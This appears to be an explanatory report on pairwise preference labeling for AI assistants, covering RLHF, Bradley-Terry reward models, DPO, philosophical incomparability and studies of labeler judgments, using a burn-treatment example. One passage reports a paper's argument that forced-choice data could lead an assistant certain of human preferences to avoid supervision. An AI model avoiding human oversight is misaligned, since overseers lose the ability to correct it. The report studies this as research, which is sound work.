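# Comparing two differently flawed responses in pairwise preference labeling

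## How preference pairs are labeled and what the labels train

Pairwise preference labeling is a method of collecting training data for AI assistants. A labeler, either a person or a language model standing in for one, reads a prompt and two responses to it, then picks the better one. Developers gather thousands of these preference pairs and use them to train an assistant toward the kind of response that labelers prefer. Part of the method's appeal is that people can tell a good answer from a bad one far more easily than they can write a good one, as Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a textbook on the subject.

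Two responses are harder to compare when they are differently flawed, meaning that each is worse than the other on at least one quality that matters. For example, one may be correct but incomplete, while the other is complete but partly wrong. The labeler then has to weigh different kinds of faults. How much that weighing affects the assistant depends on how the labeler can record it and on the mathematics used to train on the labels.

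### Two answers about a burn

Suppose a user asks how to treat a minor burn at home and when to see a doctor. Answer A tells the user to hold the burn under cool running water for 20 minutes and then cover it. Everything in it is correct, but it doesn't say when to see a doctor. This is an omission, meaning something the prompt called for that the response does not contain. Answer B covers both parts of the question, but it advises putting ice on the burn.

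Both answers have real faults. The American Burn Association's *Burn First Aid* warns against ice because it can worsen the damage. It also tells people to seek medical attention if a burn gets worse, becomes infected or does not begin to heal within a few days. In Britain, the NHS's *Burns and scalds* tells people to go straight to emergency care for a burn that is very large or deep, on the face, or caused by acid, chemicals or electricity. A user who reads only answer A learns none of this. Someone with a small burn from a pan probably loses little by that and could be hurt by B's ice, but someone who mistakes a chemical burn for a minor one probably loses more from A's omission than from B's ice.

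Here are illustrative scores for the two answers, out of 5:

| | Accuracy | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 5 | 2 |
| Answer B | 3 | 5 |

A labeler who adds the scores gets 7 for A and 8 for B, and prefers B. A labeler who counts accuracy double gets 12 for A and 11 for B, and prefers A. They give opposite labels even though they agree on every fact about the answers.

### From the label to the assistant

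The classic way to train an assistant from labels is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used RLHF to build InstructGPT, an early instruction-following assistant. The team started from GPT-3, which could continue a text but often didn't do what the user wanted. They fine-tuned it on about 13,000 prompts, most of them paired with answers that labelers wrote.

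Labelers then ranked four to nine responses, mostly samples from the fine-tuned model, for each of about 33,000 prompts. Ranking four responses yields six pairs, and ranking nine yields 36. The labelers, about 40 contractors, had instructions to infer what the user meant and to skip a prompt if the task was very unclear. On average, two labelers agreed on a comparison 72.6% of the time. That average covers pairs of every kind, so agreement could be much lower on pairs like the burn answers.

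The comparisons trained a reward model, a language model modified to read a prompt and a response and output a numerical score for the response. In the last stage, the assistant wrote responses to about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the assistant to earn higher scores. A penalty kept the assistant from drifting too far from the fine-tuned model it started as. No labeler judged responses at this stage, so the reasons behind the labelers' earlier choices could affect the assistant only through the reward model's scores.

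If the labeler picks A in the burn pair, the dataset gains a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response, but no record of whether ice or doctors affected the choice. The reward model has to infer from thousands of other pairs what A had that B lacked, which might be accuracy or just a shorter length. If the labeler picks B, the chosen response contains the bad advice about ice. Lambert points out that the chosen answer in preference data is often not correct, only better than the alternative, and that models can still learn from such pairs. That seems right, but the label applies to the whole response, so training on this pair raises B's score with the ice advice included, and only other pairs can teach the model that the advice was a mistake.

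### The Bradley-Terry formula

Training a reward model requires a link between scores, which nobody observes, and choices, which labelers make. The standard link is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that statisticians also use to rank sports teams from match results. Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores of the two responses. The probability that a labeler prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = r(A) − r(B).

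The difference d is the reward gap. If the reward model gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 1, the gap is 1, e^(−1) is about 0.37, and the predicted probability that a labeler chooses A is 1/1.37, or 0.73. (The match with the agreement rate at OpenAI is a coincidence.) A gap of 0 gives 0.50, a gap of 2 gives 0.88, and a gap of −1 gives 0.27.

Training runs the formula in reverse. It starts from the labels and looks for scores that make those labels probable. For one pair, the quantity to minimize is

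loss = −ln P(chosen preferred to rejected) = ln(1 + e^(−d)),

where d is now the score of the chosen response minus the score of the rejected one. With A ahead by 1, the loss is 0.31 if the labeler chose A and 1.31 if the labeler chose B. Each training step pushes the chosen score up relative to the rejected one, and it pushes harder the more the label contradicts the current scores: in this example the push has a strength of 0.27 after a label for A and 0.73 after a label for B.

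With a single label for A, widening the gap always lowers the loss a little further, so no finite gap minimizes it. When labelers disagree, one does. If 100 labelers judge the burn pair and 73 choose A, the average loss is lowest at a gap of almost exactly 1. Developers rarely have 100 labels for a pair, though. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, observe that a given response usually appears in only one comparison. The reward model therefore has to estimate how much labelers would disagree about the burn pair from labels on similar pairs.

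### One score for each response

The formula uses one number per response, so A's 5 for accuracy and 2 for completeness have to be reduced to a single r(A), and B's 3 and 5 to a single r(B).

Sun and colleagues justify this by assuming that every response has one fixed value for its prompt, and that each labeler perceives that value with some personal bias and picks whichever response looks better. If the difference between the biases on the two responses follows a logistic distribution, a particular bell-shaped curve, the Bradley-Terry formula follows exactly. They note that other assumptions lead to the same formula. Under their assumptions, labelers disagree because they are all estimating the same values and their biases lead some of them to the wrong choice.

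That is a poor description of the two labelers who gave accuracy different weights. Neither misperceived anything, and they will disagree again in the same direction whenever one response is more accurate and the other more complete. If such labelers split evenly over the burn pair, the best-fitting gap is 0, the same as for two copies of one answer.

Giving each response a single score also makes the predictions for different pairs depend on one another. If A scores 1 point higher than B, and B scores 1 point higher than a third answer C, then A must score 2 points higher than C, and 88% of labelers should prefer A to C. Real labels may not fit this pattern. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) show in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that when no set of scores can reproduce the labelers' choices, training with enough data and successful optimization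 produces the closest Bradley-Terry approximation to the actual choice probabilities, with more weight on the pairs that appear more often in the data. Training still gives every response a score, but the scores don't show how poorly the formula fits the labels.

### Only the gap counts

The formula depends on r(A) and r(B) only through their difference, so adding the same number to both scores changes neither the predicted probability nor the loss. For example, scores of 2 for A and 1 for B fit a label preferring A as well as scores of −8 and −9 do.

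This is harmless for most purposes, and developers can set the zero point by convention. Before starting reinforcement learning, Ouyang and colleagues shifted their reward model's scores so that the answers written by labelers averaged 0.

A label for A over B doesn't show whether A is any good, which matters more when both answers are flawed. A pair of excellent answers and a pair of dangerous ones can get the same label and produce the same loss. If two answers about treating a burn both fall short, a reward model can learn this only from comparisons with something better, such as a third answer that both recommends cool water and explains when to see a doctor. If the dataset has no such comparison for this prompt, the model has to generalize from prompts that have one.

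### The same formula without a reward model

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, trains the assistant on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The procedure in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) is to sample two responses to each prompt, have people label which is better, and adjust the assistant to lower a loss on those labels. The loss is again the Bradley-Terry loss, but with the score replaced by this quantity: β × ln(p_new / p_ref). Here p_new is the probability that the assistant in training would write the response, p_ref is the probability that a frozen reference model would write it, and β is a constant that controls how strongly training holds the assistant to the reference. A response therefore scores higher the more likely the assistant is to write it relative to the reference. In the derivation, the score has another term, which would require summing over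 every possible response to compute. That term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one response's score is subtracted from the other's, and DPO is practical because the term never has to be computed. Lambert describes a drawback, which is that training often makes the assistant less likely to write even the preferred response, though the probability of the rejected one falls further. Lambert also reports that most of the popular datasets for DPO and similar methods now use labels from language models, which doesn't change the mathematics.

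### What a labeler can record

Labeling projects differ in what they let a labeler put down. Five formats cover most of the possibilities:

- A forced choice requires the labeler to name a winner and offers no tie.
- A tie option lets the labeler record that neither response is preferred, without giving a reason.
- A "both bad" option lets the labeler reject the two responses together.
- A strength scale asks how much better the preferred response is, for example "slightly" or "much".
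- Per-attribute ratings ask for a separate score on each quality, such as accuracy and completeness.

Some scales for rating the strength of a preference also allow ties. Lambert gives examples of a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale that has no tie because an even number of steps leaves no midpoint.

The labeling format determines how much of the labeler's judgment about the burn pair is recorded. A forced choice records only "A" or "B". On a strength scale, "A is slightly better" could mean that the answers barely differ, or that they differ a lot in two ways that nearly cancel out. Only the per-attribute ratings show that the labeler found A more accurate and B more complete.

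Training may not use everything labelers record. Ouyang and colleagues had labelers rate overall quality from 1 to 7 and mark specific faults, including "gives harmful advice", which would presumably have applied to B's advice about ice. The loss for their reward model used only which response ranked higher. Developers often discard the strength of a preference too. According to Lambert, the most common practice is to reduce strength labels to a chosen and a rejected response. Meta did use them for Llama 2, with a loss that favored a wider gap between the two responses' scores when the preference was stronger, but dropped this for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains. Ties fit worst, because the Bradley-Terry formula gives probabilities only to "A" and "B", and these add up to 1, which leaves no probability for a tie. A developer can discard tied pairs or use an extended formula that includes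 ties.

### Four reasons for not choosing

Suppose a labeler declines to pick between two answers about treating a burn. The answers may be equally good, as when both recommend 20 minutes of cool water and list the same warning signs in different words. In that case, the reward gap between them should be 0.

The difference may also be too small for the labeler to notice in a few minutes. If one answer is only a little clearer, a closer reading or a larger group of labelers would probably identify it as better. Treating the gap between the answers as 0 is then slightly wrong but does little damage.

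A labeler may also not know that ice harms a burn, and so be unable to tell whether answer B contains an error or good advice. A gap of 0 could be badly wrong in this case. Looking up the American Burn Association's advice would correct it, but adding more labelers who don't know this either would not.

The last possibility is that the answers are incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. This labeler knows that ice is harmful, has noticed that A never mentions a doctor, and has thought about how much each fault matters. Philosophers disagree about whether this can happen or whether every apparent example is one of the other three cases. If it can, no reward gap represents it correctly, since a positive gap means A is better, a negative gap means B is better, and a gap of 0 means they are equal.

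## When neither answer is better and they are not equal

Adding up the scores for the burn answers treats one point of accuracy as worth one point of completeness, and counting accuracy double treats it as worth two. A labeler might object that no weighting is right. That could mean that accuracy and completeness have no common unit, or that neither answer is better and they aren't equal either. Philosophers have used the word "incommensurable" for both claims and for several others. The philosopher Ruth Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, describes the result as "a jumble of loosely related ideas". It helps to use "incommensurable" only for qualities that have no common unit, and "incomparable" for responses that aren't equal even though neither is better.

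Incommensurable qualities don't always make responses incomparable. Suppose one answer about treating a burn is accurate but leaves out a minor warning sign, while another lists every sign but tells the user to hold the burn over a flame. A labeler can tell that the accurate answer is better without a common unit for accuracy and completeness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* gives the example of someone who is sure that oatmeal is a better breakfast than cereal but can't say how much better.

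Whether one answer is better also depends on the criterion. If a guideline tells labelers to judge accuracy alone, A is better, but the difficulty remains when they have to say which answer is better overall.

### The small-improvement argument

A labeler who can't choose between A and B might simply think they are equal. The small-improvement argument is a way to check. Answer A tells the user to cover the burn but not what to cover it with. Let A+ be the same answer with one more correct sentence that fills this gap. The argument then goes:

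1. Neither A nor B is better than the other.
2. A+ is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.
4. If A and B were equally good, anything better than A would also be better than B. A+ is better than A but not better than B, so A and B are not equally good.

Premise 3 is plausible because the added sentence has little to do with what made the choice hard. A+ still doesn't say when to see a doctor, and B still recommends ice. By contrast, if two answers give the same correct advice in different words, adding a useful sentence to one makes it the better answer, as it should if the two were equal before.

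The improvement has to be small. If A also explained when to see a doctor, it would clearly beat B whether or not the original answers were equal. A labeler could also dispute the premises. One who thinks that harmful advice disqualifies an answer will say that A was better all along.

Forced-choice labels are poorly suited to testing this. Suppose A and B have equal reward scores and A+ scores 0.1 higher. The Bradley-Terry formula then predicts that 52.5% of labelers will choose A+ over B. It would take roughly 3,000 labels on that one pair to distinguish that result reliably from an even split. Allowing labelers to answer "neither is better" gives far more direct evidence.

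### Incomparable, vague, on a par or unknown

Joseph Raz applied the argument to a choice between a successful career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. Neither seemed better, and even a slightly improved legal career did not seem better than the musical one. Raz concluded that such options are incomparable. On his view, "A is better", "B is better" and "they are equal" are all false of the burn pair.

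The argument may not support this conclusion. *The small improvement argument* (*Synthese*, 2008) points out that comparative words such as "better than" are vague. Premise 3 requires "A+ is better than B" to be false. If the statement is instead neither true nor false, a careful labeler will decline to assert it, which looks the same as judging it false.

John Broome thinks vagueness explains these cases. There may be no definite answer to whether A is better than B, just as there may be none to whether a man with thinning hair is bald, even if we count his hairs. Broome also argues that vagueness rules out incomparability. If we add correct details to A one at a time until it clearly beats B, some version along the way should be a borderline case, where "B is better" is false but "this version is better" is neither true nor false. Broome's "collapsing principle" holds that when one of these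 claims is false and the other is not, the other is true. The borderline version would then be better than B after all. Incomparability could therefore exist only if a single extra detail turned an incomparable answer into a better one. No detail seems that important, so Broome rejects incomparability.

This reasoning depends on the collapsing principle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics have produced many counterexamples to it. *Incommensurability and Vagueness* also casts doubt on Broome's argument, and describes a formal model that allows both vagueness and incomparability. Vagueness is still a simple explanation of the burn pair, since nearly everyone accepts that some words are vague, but Broome has not shown that it is the only explanation.

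Chang accepts that neither of two such options is better and that they aren't equal, but denies that they are incomparable. She thinks they can stand in a fourth relation, which she calls parity. Her example is the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. To apply her argument to the burn case, we would remove correct details from A until little more than "cover it" is left. That version is clearly worse than B, so it is comparable with B. We would then restore the details one at a time. Chang's premise is that a small difference in one respect can't turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one. If that is right, every version is comparable with B, including the original A.

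*Heaps and Chains* (Elson, 2014) objects that this argument resembles the paradox of the heap. Removing one grain of sand never seems to turn a heap into something else, but it would be a mistake to infer that a single grain is a heap. If "comparable with" is vague, a long chain of small steps is just as unreliable. Chang anticipated this problem, but Elson argues that her argument still depends on the vagueness. If Elson is right, parity may still exist, but the chain of slightly different answers doesn't establish it.

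The remaining view is that either one response is better or the two are exactly equal, and the labeler doesn't know which. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, calls this a minority position among philosophers and rejects it. Wang uses an example from Jean-Paul Sartre, whose student had to choose between joining the Free French forces and staying with his mother. Wang argues that the choice would still be hard even if the student knew exactly what each option would lead to. Choosing between A and B could also still be hard for a labeler who knew how many readers would injure themselves with ice after reading B and how many would neglect a serious burn after reading A.

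A defender can reply that this labeler knows all the medical facts but not how much each harm matters. That is consistent, but the defender must then accept that some exact number of minor ice injuries is as bad as one neglected chemical burn, even though nobody could ever find out what it is.

A simpler kind of ignorance can produce the same judgments on the small-improvement test. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, describe a chooser who can tell two options apart only when their values differ by more than some threshold. If the threshold is 0.6 and A is worth 1.0, B 1.5 and A+ 1.7, the chooser notices that A+ is better than A but can't separate either one from B. These judgments match the pattern in the argument, even though all three answers have exact values and B is better than A. So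 a labeler's judgments on the test are evidence against equality but can't prove incomparability.

These views lead to different advice for developers. If labelers lack knowledge, better-informed labelers or more time should help. If "better" is vague, developers can make it more precise with a rule such as "accuracy comes first", though they would be choosing a standard rather than discovering one. If Raz or Chang is right, no amount of research will show that one response is better.

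Unranked pairs also raise a puzzle. If picking either response is justified, someone could replace A+ with B, then B with A, and end up with A, which is plainly worse than A+. Broome replies that choosing B over A+ also means rejecting everything worse than A+, so a person who later takes A has to repudiate the earlier choice. This may work for one person's career, but it helps less with a preference dataset, where different labelers make the choices and none has to stand by the others' decisions.

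### Rankings that leave pairs unranked

A partial order is a ranking that can leave some pairs unranked. It requires only that nothing is better than itself, and that if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, then X is better than Z.

One way to get a partial order is Pareto dominance, where a response wins only if it is at least as good as the other on every quality and better on at least one. In the burn pair, A scores 5 to B's 3 on accuracy, and B scores 5 to A's 2 on completeness, so neither wins. If the extra sentence in A+ raises its completeness score to 2.5, A+ beats A but is still unranked against B, as in the small-improvement argument.

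No single set of scores can reproduce this. Benavoli and colleagues state that under any scoring, if X is better than Y, then any other option Z must be worse than X or better than Y. Otherwise Z would have to score at least as high as X and no higher than Y, which is impossible when X scores higher than Y. The burn answers violate this condition because A+ is better than A, but B is neither worse than A+ nor better than A.

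Pareto dominance leaves too many pairs unranked to be a general theory of what is better. It can't rank an accurate answer with one trivial omission above a complete answer that recommends a flame. Wang makes the same point with a much more extreme choice, between preventing the Holocaust and eating a piece of cake. The choice is easy, but neither option dominates the other if eating cake has any value.

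A more discriminating method uses a set of utility functions, each of which scores every response. One response is better than another only if it scores higher on every function in the set. Suppose reasonable people could give accuracy between 50% and 70% of the weight and completeness the rest. The table shows the results at three weights and includes a version of A that also mentions most of the warning signs.

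| Response (accuracy, completeness) | Accuracy weight 0.5 | Accuracy weight 0.6 | Accuracy weight 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (5, 2) | 3.50 | 3.80 | 4.10 |
| A+ (5, 2.5) | 3.75 | 4.00 | 4.25 |
| A with most warning signs (5, 4) | 4.50 | 4.60 | 4.70 |
| B (3, 5) | 4.00 | 3.80 | 3.60 |

B beats A at a weight of 0.5, ties with it at 0.6, and loses to it at 0.7, so the pair is unranked. A+ beats A at every weight but loses to B at 0.5, so it is unranked against B too. The version with most of the warning signs beats B throughout the range. Pareto dominance would leave these two unranked because B is still slightly more complete.

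If the set contains every weight from 0 to 1, the method gives the same results as Pareto dominance. If it contains only one weight, every pair has a winner or a tie. The results therefore depend on the range of weights, and it's not obvious why a weight of 0.7 should be reasonable and 0.71 not. This is a version of Broome's problem about sharp edges. The mathematics also doesn't show whether an unranked pair is incomparable or on a par. Wlodek Rabinowicz, for example, defines parity in a similar way, with two things on a par when it is permissible to prefer either one.

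Wang suggests building this into AI systems. A system would contain several reward models that give slightly different weights to its objectives, and it would prefer an option only when all of them ranked it first. Otherwise, it would treat the choice as hard. Wang does not test this idea. I expect the models' rankings would also differ for many other reasons, such as too little training data, and a developer would have to separate those differences from the ones caused by the weights.

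### Looking for incomplete preferences in people

A person's preferences are incomplete if they leave some pairs unranked. Incomplete preferences are hard to detect because a person who has to choose will choose something. Experimenters have therefore offered people ways to avoid choosing.

One way to test for incomplete preferences is to let people postpone a choice. In a 2006 experiment by Danan and Ziegelmeyer, people could put off choosing between a gamble and a sure amount of money until a later session, and some did so even when it cost them a little. Cettolin and Riedl (2015), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty*, point out that this is evidence of incomplete preferences only if we assume that such preferences are connected to a liking for flexibility. A person might also pay to keep an option open for other reasons.

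Cettolin and Riedl ran an experiment closer to the small-improvement argument. They gave 55 people 21 choices between two urns, with a prize of €15 for drawing a ball of the winning color. One urn had a known mix of red and black balls, which changed by five balls from each choice to the next. The other always had the same unknown mix. Participants could pick an urn or click "I am indifferent between the two urns", in which case a random device picked for them.

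Someone with complete preferences should click that button at most once, because if an urn with a 45% chance of winning is exactly as good as the unknown urn, then an urn with a 50% chance must be better. The researchers excluded people who had made plainly bad choices, such as passing up a certain win, which left 35. Of these, 48% clicked the button at least twice, 29% once and 23% never. Most of those who clicked it more than once did so on consecutive choices. The results were similar when the analysis included everyone.

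Carelessness doesn't seem to explain this. In a second experiment, a sure payment of €7.50 replaced the unknown urn, and only 10% of the 40 people in the analysis used the button more than once. In a third, which raised the prize for the unknown urn to €20, about 60% of 38 people used the button repeatedly, and they tended to do so when the known urn had a higher chance of winning. That is what one would expect if the larger prize had made the unknown urn more attractive but no easier to compare.

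A wish to randomize doesn't by itself show that preferences are incomplete. A person with a complete ranking might enjoy having a random device decide, or want to hedge between the urns. *Revealed preferences under uncertainty* (2019), the published version of the study, therefore adds an experiment to distinguish incomplete preferences from some of these other explanations. Cettolin and Riedl report that about half of their subjects behaved consistently with a model of incomplete preferences. In *Difficult Decisions*, Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025) developed another test and concluded that people randomize because they are indifferent, want to hedge, or can't rank the options.

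These experiments are good evidence that people can be unable to rank two options and still not consider them equal. They are weaker evidence about answers A and B. People struggle to rank the urns because they don't know the odds, which is more like not knowing whether ice harms a burn than like knowing that it does and being unable to weigh that error against an omission.

Costa‐Gomes, Cueva and colleagues (2022), in *Choice, deferral, and consistency*, used real goods instead of gambles. They required one group to choose and let another defer choosing for a small cost. When people in the second group did choose, their choices were generally more consistent than those of the first group. This may be partly because they skipped the hardest choices. Even so, the result is relevant to preference labeling because it suggests that forcing people to choose adds inconsistent choices to the data.

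### Preference data without an unranked option

Wang argues that we can't learn what people value from preference data when a choice is hard. Someone who chooses Lisbon over Barcelona for a vacation may have preferred Lisbon, picked arbitrarily without a preference, or formed a preference by thinking about what they wanted. The recorded choice is the same in all three cases. A label for A over B is ambiguous in the same way, and training a reward model on it counts even an arbitrary pick as evidence that A is better.

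Benavoli and colleagues model repeated picks like these by giving a person two utility functions. When forced to choose, the person combines them with a weight that varies from one occasion to the next. In the burn example, the two functions could be the accuracy and completeness scores, so the labeler would choose A whenever accuracy gets more than 60% of the weight. If that weight averages 65% with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the labeler will choose A about 69% of the time and B the rest.

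Fitting the Bradley-Terry formula to those choices gives A a lead of about 0.8. This labeler looks like someone who often makes mistakes, but only the weight has changed. They would always choose a response that was ahead on both qualities, however small the lead.

The paper then considers an AI assistant that can act, do nothing or defer to a human. If the assistant is certain about what the human wants and regards the human as error-prone, it never gains by deferring. Forced choices make a rational person look error-prone, so they could lead such an assistant to avoid supervision. A rational person who can report that options are incomparable no longer gives the assistant this reason to avoid supervision. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that current alignment practice is "flawed from the start" because it generally requires people to state a preference.

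I think the point about data is stronger than the point about supervision. The point about supervision depends on an assistant that has no uncertainty about human preferences, and the paper recommends against building one. The point about data requires only that people weigh qualities a little differently from one occasion to the next, which seems very likely. Still, the paper's experiments use simulated preferences, so they don't show how many pairs in real datasets are incomparable, or whether recording them would produce a better assistant.

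The obvious remedy is to let labelers say that neither response is better. Benavoli and colleagues show that a model can learn from such answers: in a simulation with two hidden utility functions, it recovered both from 100 choices in which the chooser could keep more than one option. (It recovered how each function ranked the options, not its exact values.)

Wang doubts that this would work with a button marked "incommensurable" (Wang's word for what this report calls incomparable). Labelers would have to distinguish incomparability from equality and from their own uncertainty, which most people have never learned to do. Training enough of them would be impractical, and relying on a few experts would make the data less representative. The urn experiment supports this doubt, since participants who apparently couldn't rank the urns clicked a button that said they were indifferent. However,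 that button was also the only way to avoid choosing an urn.

Developers could instead ask for ordinary judgments and run the small-improvement test themselves. Labelers would compare A with B, A+ with A, and A+ with B, and could answer "no preference" each time. They wouldn't need to know any philosophy. But each pair would take three comparisons and an edited response, and the results still couldn't distinguish an incomparable pair from a vague one or from a difference too small to notice.

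## Incomplete against inaccurate answers in long-form question answering

Developers can get a label for the burn pair without settling whether answers A and B are comparable by giving labelers a rule for which fault counts more. Long-form question answering, where a system answers in a paragraph or more, is a good place to examine such rules because a long answer can be both incomplete and inaccurate.

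### Truth first, completeness second

Han, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *RAG-QA Arena*, built a benchmark for systems that search a collection of documents and write an answer from what they find. Labelers saw a question and two answers, usually one from a person and one from a language model. The instructions gave four steps, in order of importance:

1. If one answer is entirely truthful and the other contains something untruthful, prefer the truthful one.
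2. If both contain something untruthful, prefer the one with less of it.
3. If both are entirely truthful, prefer the one with more truthful or helpful information.
4. If the answers look equally good or are too hard to tell apart, choose "Not sure".

The labeler decides the burn pair at step 1. Everything in A is correct and B recommends ice, so A wins, however much it leaves out. Completeness counts only at step 3, which a labeler reaches only if neither answer contains an error. Other developers have also told labelers which qualities to put first, including OpenAI for InstructGPT and NVIDIA for its HelpSteer datasets.

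The rule is equivalent to giving accuracy far more weight than completeness. With whole-number scores from 1 to 5, one answer can lead by at most 4 points on completeness, while the smallest possible lead on accuracy is 1 point. The more accurate answer therefore always wins if accuracy's weight is above 0.8, since 0.8 × 1 equals 0.2 × 4. A labeler who considers weights from 0.5 to 0.7 reasonable would leave the burn pair unranked, but the rule ranks it.

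The label still depends on what the labeler knows. Under the instructions, a claim counts as untruthful if its truth is hard to determine, so a labeler who is unsure about ice also prefers A. But a labeler who is confident that ice helps will find no error in either answer, move on to step 3 and choose B. The labelers had only the question and the two answers, not the documents behind them.

Three labelers judged each pair, and the majority decided. A pair without a majority counted as a tie. Ties made up 8% to 14% of the human results, depending on which answers the labelers compared, and 3% to 5% of the results from a GPT-4 model that followed the same steps. Some of the human ties may reflect disagreement among the labelers.

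When each pair had one answer from a person and one from a language model, human and GPT-4 labels agreed only moderately, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.44 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Since the human labelers and GPT-4 had the same priorities, they presumably differed over which claims were true and how much useful information each answer contained.

One of the worked examples in the instructions is also less strict than the rule. It compares two answers about what cooks once did with egg whites. The longer answer includes the phrase "and as a size", which the instructions call meaningless without more context. Lack of context is one of their reasons for counting a claim as untruthful, so the shorter answer should win at step 1. But the instructions recommend labeling the shorter answer slightly worse, apparently because completeness outweighed a small flaw.

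### One true line against a page with a wrong date

Suppose a user asks why the Berlin Wall fell. One answer is a single true sentence saying that mass protests pushed East Germany's government into opening the border in November 1989. The other is a full page about the economy, the Soviet Union, the protests in Leipzig and the press conference that sent crowds to the checkpoints. Its only mistake is dating Hungary's opening of its border to 1988 instead of 1989. Under the rule, labelers would prefer the one-sentence answer.

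The rule has some merit here. One error makes the whole page less useful, because a reader who doesn't know which date is wrong can't safely copy any of them. The rule is also easy to apply, since a labeler can stop after finding one error in one answer and none in the other. It also discourages systems from padding answers with guesses.

But the user asked why the Wall fell, and the page explains this much better. Under the rule, the page gets no credit for that, and a wrong date counts as much as a dangerous instruction. The rule also puts long answers at a disadvantage, since every added claim is another chance to fail step 1.

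That disadvantage can be large. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) had GPT-4o write biographies of different lengths, then checked each individual fact against Wikipedia and, if necessary, Google results. About 94.5% of the facts were supported in 100-word biographies and 90.5% in 500-word ones. For descriptions of topics such as a virus, the figure fell from 98.1% to 96.9%. The main cause seems to be that the model runs out of facts it knows well, since its accuracy fell more when it kept writing about one topic than when it covered several.

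In one of their experiments, the biographies contained about 60 facts after the first sentence, and about 9% of those were unsupported. That is five or six errors per biography, so most of them would presumably lose to a single true sentence. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models probably make fewer mistakes. But as long as each extra claim carries some risk of error, the rule favors shorter answers.

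Han and colleagues used their labels to evaluate systems, so their results don't show what training on such labels would do. A reward model trained on them might learn to give high scores to short, cautious answers. One fix would be to limit step 1 to errors that could change what the reader does or how well they understand the answer. The page about the Wall would then beat the single line, and A would still beat B. But labelers would then have to decide which errors matter, which brings back some of the weighing the rule was meant to avoid.

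### What experts and crowdworkers noticed

A rule about errors and omissions is useful only if labelers can spot them. To study this, Xu, Song and colleagues (2023), in *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, hired 13 experts in biology, physics, chemistry, economics, law, technology and history, all with at least a bachelor's degree in their field. The experts made 260 judgments on 140 pairs of answers to questions from Reddit. In 75 pairs, one answer was by GPT-3 and the other by a person, and in the rest both were by people. The experts spent 15 to 30 minutes on each question and wrote a paragraph justifying each choice.

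The researchers compared 50 of these justifications with 50 from crowdworkers who had judged answers for WebGPT, an OpenAI system that searched the web before answering.

| Number of justifications, out of 50 | Experts | Crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned factuality | 36 | 20 |
| Gave completeness as a deciding factor | 12 | 6 |

Crowdworkers were much more likely to choose an answer because it was concise or specific. In both groups, the most common deciding factor was how easy the answer was to follow.

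Crowdworkers had more trouble spotting factual errors because they generally checked claims against the documents WebGPT had retrieved, which covered only part of each answer. Judging completeness requires knowing what a full answer would contain, which a few retrieved articles may not show. For example, one question asked why people go bald on top but keep hair at the sides. An expert preferred an answer that gave hormonal and environmental causes over one that gave a single theory, but noted that both left out genetics. A crowdworker could have noticed that only one answer mentioned the environment, but neither answer would have led them to think of genetics.

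The comparison of counts is less clean than it looks, because the two groups judged different questions and different systems. The experts judged answers from GPT-3, which wrote without sources, while the non-experts judged answers from WebGPT, which had them, so the experts may have had more errors to mention. The experts' justifications were also about three times as long. The explanations of why non-experts miss errors and omissions are more convincing than the size of the gap between the groups.

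Experts also disagreed with each other. In the four fields with more than one expert, Fleiss' kappa, a similar measure for any number of labelers, ranged from 0.40 in economics to 0.65 in history. Xu and colleagues attribute the disagreement to experts valuing qualities such as completeness differently, like the two labelers who gave different weights to the burn scores. They recommend rating those qualities separately instead of asking for an overall preference.

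GPT-3 is now outdated, but the finding about completeness has held up in later work. Sachdeva, Song and colleagues (2024) had experts in the same seven fields compare human and GPT-4 answers to 698 questions and mark the faulty passages. The experts preferred GPT-4's answer 81% of the time. Answers from both sources scored well on factuality and relevance but poorly on completeness, and they often included unhelpful examples or links. Experts still disagreed about which answer was better, especially in physics, where their agreement, measured on a small subset of the questions, was close to chance.

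### Clinicians' preferences and their own safety ratings

Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026), in *Preferred, Not Safer*, examined whether medical experts choose the safer answer. They analyzed 26,804 comparisons by more than 700 clinicians, covering 13 language models and 76 specialties. Without knowing which model had written each answer, the clinicians chose the better one and rated the answers from −2 to 2 on qualities such as accuracy and harmlessness.

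For about 5,200 comparisons, the researchers had complete ratings from the same clinician for both answers. Their published rates imply the following breakdown:

| Rating of the chosen answer compared with the rejected one | Higher | Equal | Lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 61.0% | 36.9% | 2.1% |
| Harmlessness | 54.0% | 42.0% | 4.0% |

Elhassan and colleagues emphasize that the chosen answer was no more harmless than the other in 46% of comparisons, and conclude that preference is a poor proxy for safety. But in most of those comparisons the two answers were rated equally harmless, so harmlessness gave the clinician no reason to choose either one. When clinicians rated one answer as more accurate, they chose it about 97% of the time. Preference therefore tracked accuracy much more closely than the paper's title suggests, though a clinician who likes an answer may also rate it more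 generously on everything.

The researchers also tested which qualities best predict the choices. They used pseudo-R², which is 0 for a model that does no better than guessing and approaches 1 as its predictions improve. A model using accuracy and harmlessness scored 0.55, one using length, clarity and completeness scored 0.59, and one using all the features scored 0.73. The two groups of qualities must overlap a lot, since 0.55 and 0.59 add up to far more than 0.73.

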